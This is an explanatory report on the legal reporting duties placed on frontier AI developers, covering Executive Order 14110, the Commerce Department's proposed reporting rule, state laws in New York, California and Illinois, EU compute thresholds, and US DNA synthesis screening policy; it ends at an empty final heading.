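# Government reporting duties and biosecurity screening requirements for frontier AI developers

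## What governments ask of frontier AI developers, and where the duties began

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Lawmakers have no agreed measure of capability, so they have mostly set thresholds based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 compliance guide from the National Law Review. The act's heaviest duties fall on developers whose yearly revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

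Only the developer can see most of what a government would want to know about a frontier model. Outsiders can try a chatbot once it is on sale, but they can't watch a training run, read unpublished test results, or find out that a model misbehaved during internal use. They may not even know that a model exists, since a developer can use one internally for months before releasing it. New York's regulator will therefore require the largest developers to summarise, every three months, how they assess catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

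The United States government first justified compulsory reporting on defence grounds. In *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), officials at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security compared the idea to the surveys the bureau had long run among defence manufacturers. They wanted to know which dangerous abilities were emerging and how well companies protected their models from foreign adversaries and misuse.

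The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that a federal collection of sensitive model details could attract attackers.

### Three kinds of duty

A reporting duty requires a frontier developer to publish information about its models or send it to an authority. In New York, from 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to DIGIT, a new state office inside the Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer concludes that an incident has occurred or learns of facts that make this reasonable to believe. If the incident carries an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also warn a competent authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to Infobae. The duty falls on the company that trains the model,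 so a business does not take it on merely by buying an ordinary AI application.

Synthesis screening is done by DNA suppliers rather than AI developers. A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA usually sends the sequence to a commercial supplier, which makes the molecule and ships it. Suppliers that screen orders first compare the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, traces the American practice from voluntary screening by the industry to government action, and finds parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand.

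The newest American example is a White House policy of 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security group, describes its terms in a commentary, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 nucleotides (the letters of a genetic sequence) or more. The same purchasing rule applies to benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

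Screening duties apply to the companies that sell DNA and the customers that buy it. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not take on these duties by training a model, however much biology it has learned. Governments discuss AI and DNA screening together because a person who designs a dangerous sequence with an AI model's help still needs someone, or some machine, to make it. AI developers have their own duties concerning biological weapons under separate rules.

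Anyone who builds or uses an automated system that makes decisions about people has a duty not to discriminate. This includes employers, lenders, landlords and the software firms that serve them. For example, a landlord who ranks applicants with a tenant-screening program may be violating the Fair Housing Act if the program uses eviction records, criminal records or credit data in a way that unlawfully shuts out a protected group. That federal statute is much older than any AI rule. The duty applies regardless of the model's size, because even a simple scoring formula can discriminate. Most landlords and employers with this duty will never train a model of any kind.

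Some states have added laws aimed specifically at algorithms. In his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), President Donald Trump singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination," saying it might force models to produce false results.

### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden put all three duties into one executive order on 30 October 2023. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is 36 pages long, and much of it covers other subjects, such as visas for AI specialists, the labelling of synthetic images and the government's own use of AI.

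Section 4.2 held the reporting duty. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require, within 90 days, that companies developing "dual-use foundation models" tell the government about three matters:

- their training activities, under way or planned;
- who held the model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

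Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The order defined a dual-use foundation model partly by dangerous capabilities, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards against such use. Until the Commerce Department settled the technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

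Section 4.4 covered those same types of weapons, and its second part dealt with synthetic DNA. The stated reason was that the risk of misuse "could be substantially increased by AI's capabilities in this area". The order gave the White House science office 180 days to write a screening framework for suppliers. Agencies that fund life-sciences research then had another 180 days to require, as a condition of funding, that recipients buy from suppliers that followed the framework. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2024) issued the framework on 29 April 2024.

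Section 7 covered civil rights. It required the Attorney General to coordinate enforcement of existing discrimination law where AI was involved, and to convene the heads of the federal civil rights offices within 90 days. The Labor Department was to publish guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring, and the housing department was to do the same for tenant screening and for advertising of housing and credit.

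These sections bound private parties to very different degrees. Section 4.2 said the Commerce Department "shall require" companies to report, citing the Defense Production Act, which gives the President powers over industry for national defence. Section 4.4 aimed only to "encourage" DNA suppliers, and its requirements fell on researchers who took federal money. Section 7 created hardly any new duties for private companies. It directed officials to act under statutes that already bound employers and landlords, and the heads of two financial regulators were only "encouraged to consider" using their powers over lenders. In its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, the AGORA database of AI policy documents classes the order as applying primarily to government. That is fair for most of the order's 36 pages, but section 4.2 is a large exception.

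The reporting and screening sections were also more closely related to each other than to civil rights. Section 4.2 required developers to report any tests they had run on whether a model lowers the barrier to biological weapons, and section 4.4 dealt with the physical material needed to make such a weapon. The order covered civil rights because it aimed to set a single, government-wide policy on AI. One signed order created all of these parts, so a critic of one part could bring down the others.

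Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) is mostly a list of rescinded orders and memoranda, with the AI order between one on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Its opening section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation, and gives no reason specific to AI. The document rescinded 78 orders and memoranda, according to a later Trump order reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*.

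Revoking the order did not automatically undo what agencies had already done under it. Trump told two of his policy directors to review those actions and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate, which allowed the screening framework to outlast the order. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, an information page for researchers, gave 26 April 2025, three months after the revocation, as the date from which federally funded buyers would probably have to check their suppliers. On 5 May 2025 Trump signed another order telling agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to a notice on *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page of ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office. The Fair Housing Act and the other civil rights statutes were unchanged,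 because a President cannot repeal a statute.

### Legal instruments, and how each comes undone

How long a duty lasts depends a good deal on its legal form. Six forms matter for the rules on AI and DNA, and some are much harder to undo than others.

A voluntary agreement is the weakest kind of commitment. The company usually faces no legal penalty for breaking its promise, and either side can withdraw at any time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements left out other frontier companies and did not let the public see the testing. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 is also voluntary. Under it, developers may let the government examine a new model for 30 days before other trusted partners receive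 it. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey from November 2026, counts the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as voluntary too. However, the Congressional Research Service also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

An executive order is a written instruction from the President, mainly to federal agencies. It has the force of law only where it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the President, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains. A President may amend or revoke any predecessor's orders without a vote, and Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months.

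A procurement term is a condition the government writes into its contracts when it buys goods or services. It applies only to companies that want the government's business, and a new administration can change it for future contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives an example from outside AI. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush made federal contractors notify their employees that the law did not require them to join a union. Bill Clinton ended the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama ended it again in 2009.

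A funding condition works the same way for grants. The November 2026 DNA policy is one, so it does not cover privately funded laboratories. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that a future administration can revise the policy and that NIST's work under it depends on available funds.

Federal agencies issue rules under powers granted by Congress, normally after publishing a proposal and taking public comments. To repeal a final rule, an agency generally has to repeat this process and give reasons that will hold up in court, which can take a year or more. A proposed rule binds nobody, and a new administration can leave it unfinished. This matters for the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024.

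A duty set by statute is the hardest to remove, though the legislature can amend or repeal the statute and a court can strike it down. Federal law can also override a state statute, which is called preemption. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted statutes on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Trump cannot repeal those statutes by order, but he can make them costly for states to keep. His December 2025 order, reproduced by vLex as *Executive Order No. 14365. Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, ties some federal funding to a state's agreement not to enforce AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. It also directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would preempt conflicting state laws.

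The next President could withdraw the DNA policy, so it is less durable than New York's statute, but a university would probably fear its penalties more than OpenAI fears the statute's fines. A first violation of the statute can bring a fine of up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a trade news report. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the first figure is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A researcher who breaks the DNA policy risks immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for federal money, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

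### Main events, October 2023 to November 2026

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110. |
| 29 April 2024 | The White House science office issues its framework for DNA synthesis screening. |
| 9 September 2024 | The Commerce Department proposes a reporting rule for frontier developers and owners of large computing clusters. |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110. |
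| 5 May 2025 | Trump orders agencies to revise or replace the 2024 screening framework. |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws. |
| January 2026 | California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, takes effect. |
| 27 March 2026 | Governor Kathy Hochul signs the final version of New York's RAISE Act. |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on voluntary review of models before release. |
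| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six technology companies sign the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. |
| 5 November 2026 | The White House issues a new national policy on DNA synthesis screening. |
| 10 November 2026 | New York opens its registration portal for large frontier developers. |
| 17 November 2026 | New York's Attorney General announces an AI enforcement unit. |

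## Which developers and models the rules cover

Whether a frontier AI law applies to a company usually depends on how much compute it used to train a model and on its revenue in the previous year. Executive Order 14110 used compute alone, and so does the European Union's AI Act. California, New York and Illinois use compute to identify frontier developers and revenue to decide which of them have heavier duties.

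The table also shows whether each law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two kinds of training that come after a model's main training run. Fine-tuning trains the model on a smaller, chosen set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts.

| Law | Compute threshold (operations) | Company-size test | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Status |
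| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10²⁶; over 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Counted in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Counted | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Same as California | Counted | In effect from 1 January 2027 |
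| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Same as California | Counted | In effect from 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | Over 10²⁵ creates a presumption | None | Counted | Duties since August 2025, full enforcement powers since August 2026 |

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the number to a presidential decree, which also uses 10²⁶.

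The three state definitions are nearly identical. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted statute, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general use and adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or who has started a training run and intends to pass the threshold, so a company can qualify months before its model is finished. New York's amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats this language. So does the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, printed before final passage. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial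 Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

According to Crowell & Moring's law firm note *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, these states' laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users there, which includes practically every major frontier developer in the world. A developer doesn't need an office in the state to be covered.

The European threshold is less rigid. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the systemic-risk tier. The European Commission can also designate a model below that figure if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and a provider can contest its classification. The three state laws have no such procedure, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside them all, however capable it is.

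The EU also has a lower tier, which starts at 10²³ training operations. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model above that figure normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Its provider has documentation and copyright duties. The Commission also considers what the model can do, so a speech-transcription system trained with 10²⁴ operations doesn't count as general-purpose because it performs only one narrow task. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

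### Working out a model's compute

For an ordinary language model there is a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Under the Commerce Department's proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), a multiplication and its addition also count as two operations. A developer that counted the pair as one would have halved its total.

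Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The training compute for Meta's model was nearly four times the European threshold but less than two-fifths of the American one. The model is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law but falls outside the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Meta would have needed to train a model of this size on about 41 trillion tokens to exceed the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

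Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters go into the formula. With 49 billion active parameters, the sum is:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 4.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴

The developer would need about 340 trillion training tokens to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, roughly 22 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1, and 34 trillion to reach the European one. A company that builds its models this way can stay below the American threshold for a long time without trying to avoid the law.

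The formula is less useful for reinforcement learning, where the model generates many attempts for each thing it learns. A developer can instead estimate the computation used in that part of training by multiplying the speed of its chips by the time they ran. The federal proposal also had a hardware threshold, which covered anyone who acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days, though real training runs are slower than the theoretical maximum.

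### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and modified models

All three state laws add the computing power used for the original training run to that used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting one large project into several smaller runs.

The federal proposal was vaguer and left open whether a company should add separate training runs together. Its definition of training covered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the reporting requirement applied to "any AI model training run" above 10²⁶ operations.

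The EU counts cumulative compute and includes more kinds of it than the state definitions do. Providers must include compute spent generating synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The state definitions don't list synthetic data.

Companies that only use, host or build applications on someone else's model are not frontier developers in New York, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The rules are less clear when a company modifies another's model. If a small firm downloads a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and fine-tunes it for a week, the modified model is arguably a frontier model, because the original run counts towards its total. The firm is probably still not a frontier developer in California and New York, since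 a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute. The Illinois bill lacks this wording, so the firm's status there is more open to dispute.

According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission treats a company that modifies another's model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, and the company's duties then cover only the modification. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, a training run that few companies could afford. Fine-tuning by the original provider never creates a new model in this sense, however large it is.

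### The lower threshold for biological models

Executive Order 14110's lower threshold of 10²³ operations applied to models trained mainly on DNA, RNA or protein sequences. Developers use far less compute to train these models than to train chatbots, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would not have covered any of them.

Some published models passed 10²³ operations. The protein model xTrimoPGLM, which appeared a few months before the order, has 100 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 10²³. EvolutionaryScale reported about 10²⁴ operations for its protein model ESM3 in 2024. The Arc Institute's DNA model Evo 2 came out in February 2025, just after Trump revoked the order. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴.

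The Commerce Department's proposed rule did not include the executive order's threshold for biological models. The department left those models to a separate survey, and revoking the order removed the threshold.

None of the surviving laws in the table has such a threshold. The state laws cover only foundation models, which must be trained on broad data and designed for general purposes, so a model trained only on DNA would probably fall outside them even at 10²⁷. The European figure is also 10²³, but it applies to models that generate language, images or video. The Commission's examples of models outside that scope include one trained with 10²⁴ operations to simulate weather or physical systems, and the Commission would presumably treat a DNA model the same way.

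The state laws define catastrophic risk partly as expert-level help in making a biological weapon, but only when the help comes from a frontier model. The definition therefore excludes help from specialised tools for designing proteins or viruses, however capable those tools are.

### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Compute only stands in for the capabilities that worry lawmakers, and the Commission itself calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

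Critics object first that a fixed threshold does not cover increasingly capable models, because developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. An ability level that took 10²⁶ operations in one year may take far fewer a few years later.

Distillation makes this worse because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get similar abilities much more cheaply. The New York legislature's first version of the RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The 2026 amendment dropped that provision, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. The EU's rule on synthetic data counts the compute used to generate training examples with the large model, which is usually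 a small part of the compute used to train that model.

Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it work for longer on each question. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can therefore perform very differently, but none of these thresholds counts the compute used to answer questions.

These objections became more concrete in 2025, when the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, its generally less capable predecessor. The laws use training compute to decide which models count as frontier models. A company that has trained one model above the 10²⁶ threshold remains a frontier developer, but it would not have to publish a report when releasing a new flagship model below the threshold. California and Illinois encourage developers to report safety incidents with models below the threshold but don't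 require it.

Defenders of compute thresholds answer that the alternatives are harder to use. A developer can estimate compute before a training run begins, whereas it can test capabilities only once there is a model to test. SB 53 tells California's Department of Technology to favour definitions that a company can apply early and without much difficulty, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two counts. It does worse on verification, because outsiders can apply the formula only if the developer publishes its parameters and tokens, as Meta did. I

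Governments can also update the threshold, but the record so far is not encouraging. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect advances such as better algorithms and hardware, which it can do without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany were already pushing for a higher threshold in July 2025, when Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and other experts also backed a revision. The experts also wanted companies to be able to rebut the presumption. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But by April the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ within months, according to Bertuzzi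 (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

The American states are slower to update their rules. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. New York's first official report recommending updates is due in 2028, and Illinois's is due in 2029.

Even a diligent regulator would have trouble choosing the new threshold. Compute budgets are growing, so more models pass any fixed threshold each year. In 2024 the Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator who wants to cover only the frontier therefore has reason to raise the threshold, but one who wants to cover every model above a given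 level of danger has reason to lower it, because efficiency gains let developers reach that level with less compute. California's legislature chose to cover only the frontier, and conceded in the statute's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

### Revenue tests and spending tests

The revenue test is meant to spare small companies. But it includes affiliates' revenue, even from outside AI, so a small laboratory owned by a large corporation still counts as a large developer.

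A company could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, yet fall below the revenue threshold because it sells nothing. It would be a frontier developer with the lighter duties, such as a basic report at release, but it would not have to publish a safety framework. New York and Illinois also direct their main civil penalties only at large frontier developers. Because the test uses the preceding calendar year's revenue, a company whose sales jump from $100 million to $2 billion in one year keeps its lighter duties until the following January.

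New York's original act would have covered this start-up. It defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute, and A&O Shearman's account mentions no minimum revenue. Spending reflects what a company is building more closely than revenue does. But compute spending depends on the price of chips, which falls over time, and on any discount from a cloud company that is also an investor. A test based on all research spending would include salaries, so it would be harder to stay below the threshold, though companies have some freedom in what they classify as research. Revenue is easier to check, particularly for companies with audited accounts.

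Public bodies are mostly outside these tests. New York exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium. New York and Illinois also define a "person" as an individual, business or other nongovernmental group, so a government laboratory that trained a frontier model would not be a frontier developer.

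## The federal reporting rule of 2023–2025 and how it ended

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to help the government obtain military supplies for the Korean War. The act gives the President powers over private industry. Congress has renewed it several times and widened its definition of "national defense", which now includes energy production, homeland security, critical infrastructure and space.

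Section 705 of the act lets the President collect whatever information is necessary or appropriate to administer it, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The power expressly covers studies of how well American industry can support national defence. The President has delegated it to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the studies. BIS usually picks one industry, sends its companies a compulsory questionnaire about matters such as staffing, supply chains, finances and research, and writes up the answers in a long assessment. Bullock (2024) points out in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, that BIS assessed the AI industry as early as 1994.

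Executive Order 14110 used the same power more broadly. BIS was to collect information continuously, with no end date, including information about models that companies had only planned.

### What section 4.2 required

The duty applied to any company developing a dual-use foundation model or "demonstrating an intent to develop" one, according to the order's text in the Federal Register (2023). These companies had to report on their current and planned training and their model weights, including the physical and digital security protecting both. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

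The company also had to report the results of its red-teaming, under guidance that NIST was to write. Until that guidance existed, the report had to include any tests the company had run on four subjects:

- whether the model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- whether it could find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them;
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
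- whether it could copy or spread itself.

The order did not require companies to run any of these tests, so a developer that had never checked whether its model could help with biological weapons had no results to report.

Owners of large computing clusters, including cloud companies that had never trained a model, had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Under a separate part of section 4.2, the Commerce Department had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. That part relied on the President's emergency powers against malicious cyber activity instead of the Defense Production Act.

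Section 4.2 required information "on an ongoing basis", which left the Commerce Department to decide when companies had to report. It set no deadline tied to a model's release, although Shepardson (2024) wrote in a Reuters report that developers had to share safety test results before releasing a model.

### The survey of January 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before the department's 90-day deadline under the order, BIS sent a survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the models in question. The survey was mandatory, though BIS later called it a pilot. Companies would have 30 days to answer, according to Shepardson, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she would treat any refusal as "a red flag". The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) connects the survey to the White House's announcement that same month that the department had begun to compel reports.

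Very little about the answers is public. The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (October 2024) reported that companies had disclosed red-team results, plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they owned. The department named no companies and described no results. It didn't say whether any company had refused, or whether officials had acted on anything they learned. The survey showed that the government could get answers from AI developers, but outsiders can't judge how useful those answers were.

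Much of the information probably concerned plans rather than existing models, because the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations was higher than the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use", as BIS noted in September 2024.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS then tried to turn the one-off survey into a permanent reporting system. It published the proposal in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024 and accepted public comments until 11 October.

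The rule would have applied to every "covered U.S. person", which included citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under American law, along with their foreign branches. The term also covered universities and non-profit research centres.

A company had to notify BIS if it was conducting a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquiring or developing a large computing cluster, or if it planned to do either within six months. The first notice could be a short email, and the company would provide the details later in answers to BIS's questions.

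| Step | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| The company notifies BIS of current activities and those planned for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| The company answers BIS's questions | 30 days after receiving them |
| The company corrects an incomplete notice or answer | 14 days after BIS points out the gap |
| The company answers follow-up questions | 7 days, with extensions on request |
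| A company with nothing further to report confirms this | Each quarter, for seven quarters in a row |

A developer that planned in early April to begin a large training run on 1 September would have had to notify BIS by 15 April. If BIS sent its questions promptly, the answers would have arrived about three months before training began. But a developer that decided on a run in late April and started it in May could have waited until 15 July to notify BIS, about two months after training began.

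BIS's questions had to cover everything that the order required developers to report, along with other information about safety, reliability or national security. BIS could also add topics. The proposed list left out a cluster's location and computing power, which the order required cluster owners to report, so BIS would have had to add those topics to ask about them. The proposal gave BIS no power to approve, delay or stop a training run or a release.

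Section 705 prohibits the government from publishing survey answers unless the President decides that withholding them would be contrary to the national defence. This protected companies' trade secrets, but it would normally have kept the public from learning anything from the reports.

The proposed text set no penalties of its own, but Bullock notes that companies could have faced civil and criminal penalties for failing to comply. Under the Defense Production Act, anyone who wilfully refuses to answer a survey can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, but the threat of prison would presumably deter its executives more.

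BIS estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If 15 companies had to report, the upper end of BIS's estimate, each would spend an average of about 333 hours, or roughly two months' work for one employee.

### Changes from the order's thresholds

BIS kept the order's main compute threshold and changed several of its other technical conditions.

| Condition | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule |
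| --- | --- | --- |
| General models | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | Over 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Networking speed within a cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of a cluster's machines | In a single data centre | No condition |
| Theoretical speed of a cluster | 10²⁰ operations per second | Over 10²⁰ operations per second, "without sparsity" |

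The higher networking speed would have excluded some clusters with slower connections. Dropping the single-site condition would have covered others, since a company could no longer have avoided reporting by spreading a cluster across several linked buildings.

Sparsity is a shortcut that lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero. Chip makers often advertise speeds that assume it, so the wording excluded those inflated figures. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip at the time, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision without sparsity. A cluster would have needed roughly 100,000 of them to reach the threshold.

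### The dispute over legal authority

Critics mainly complained that Biden had used a defence-production law to supervise a civilian technology. *Preventing Abuse of the Defense Production Act* (Schmidt and Kimbrell, 2024), a letter from the libertarian Americans for Prosperity Foundation to a House subcommittee, argued that the act lacked checks and balances and that presidents had already abused it, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic. In October the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked BIS to withdraw the proposal, arguing that AI was not an emergency, that the reporting would go on indefinitely, and that companies would have to hand over sensitive commercial information.

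Bullock recalls that President George H. W. Bush took a similar view in 1992, when he objected to peacetime surveys under section 705, saying they would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who owned and worked in American businesses.

In its proposal, BIS gave defence reasons for collecting each kind of information. It said that military equipment makers already used AI in aircraft and tanks, so the government needed to know which companies could supply more powerful models. The government needed test results because an unreliable model could cause a fatal accident in military use, and security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model that the armed forces depended on. BIS also argued that the government had to prepare for adversaries who might use these models to develop weapons.

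The last argument is the broadest, because if preparing for an enemy's use of a technology is enough, the government could demand information about almost any technology with dangerous uses. But section 705 is itself broad, and it doesn't limit surveys to emergencies or to weapons makers. Bullock adds that the act doesn't prohibit continuous surveys, and that presidents of both parties had used it for other purposes, such as supplying natural gas to California during its 2000–2001 energy crisis. He concludes that the critics' policy argument was reasonable but their legal argument was much weaker.

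That seems right on the text, although the government had no close precedent for permanent quarterly reporting. A court would also have had to interpret the act for itself, because in June 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

No court ruled on the question. The foundation sued in January 2024, but Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach* (2024) describes a suit for government records on why the administration had invoked the act. Bullock thought a challenge to the rule itself would probably have to come from a company that had to report, and none of the leading AI companies seemed interested in bringing one.

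### What the public comments asked for

The developers' comments were mostly about the details, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected to mandatory reporting as such. According to Bullock, Anthropic wanted to report twice a year instead of quarterly, to have more time to answer questions, and to have its answers handled securely. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security and to restrict how officials used it.

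Under the quarterly schedule, each six-month forecast overlapped the next by three months, so BIS could have seen when a company changed its plans. Anthropic's timetable of two reports a year would have removed that overlap if the forecasts had still covered six months.

SIIA (2024), a software industry association, accepted that BIS had a role but was concerned about quarterly reporting. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, asked in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) for adjustments so that the rule wouldn't disadvantage open-source models, which others can download and modify.

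Other groups wanted BIS to collect more. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted companies to report unforeseen model behaviour within a week of discovering it. It also asked for the raw data from red-teaming and anonymised profiles of the testers. The raw data would have let officials check a company's conclusions instead of relying on its summary.

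In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommended a voluntary reporting channel for individual employees and outside parties. Under the proposed rule, only the company would have reported to BIS, so an employee who thought a report was misleading would have had no dedicated way to tell BIS.

### Revocation and after

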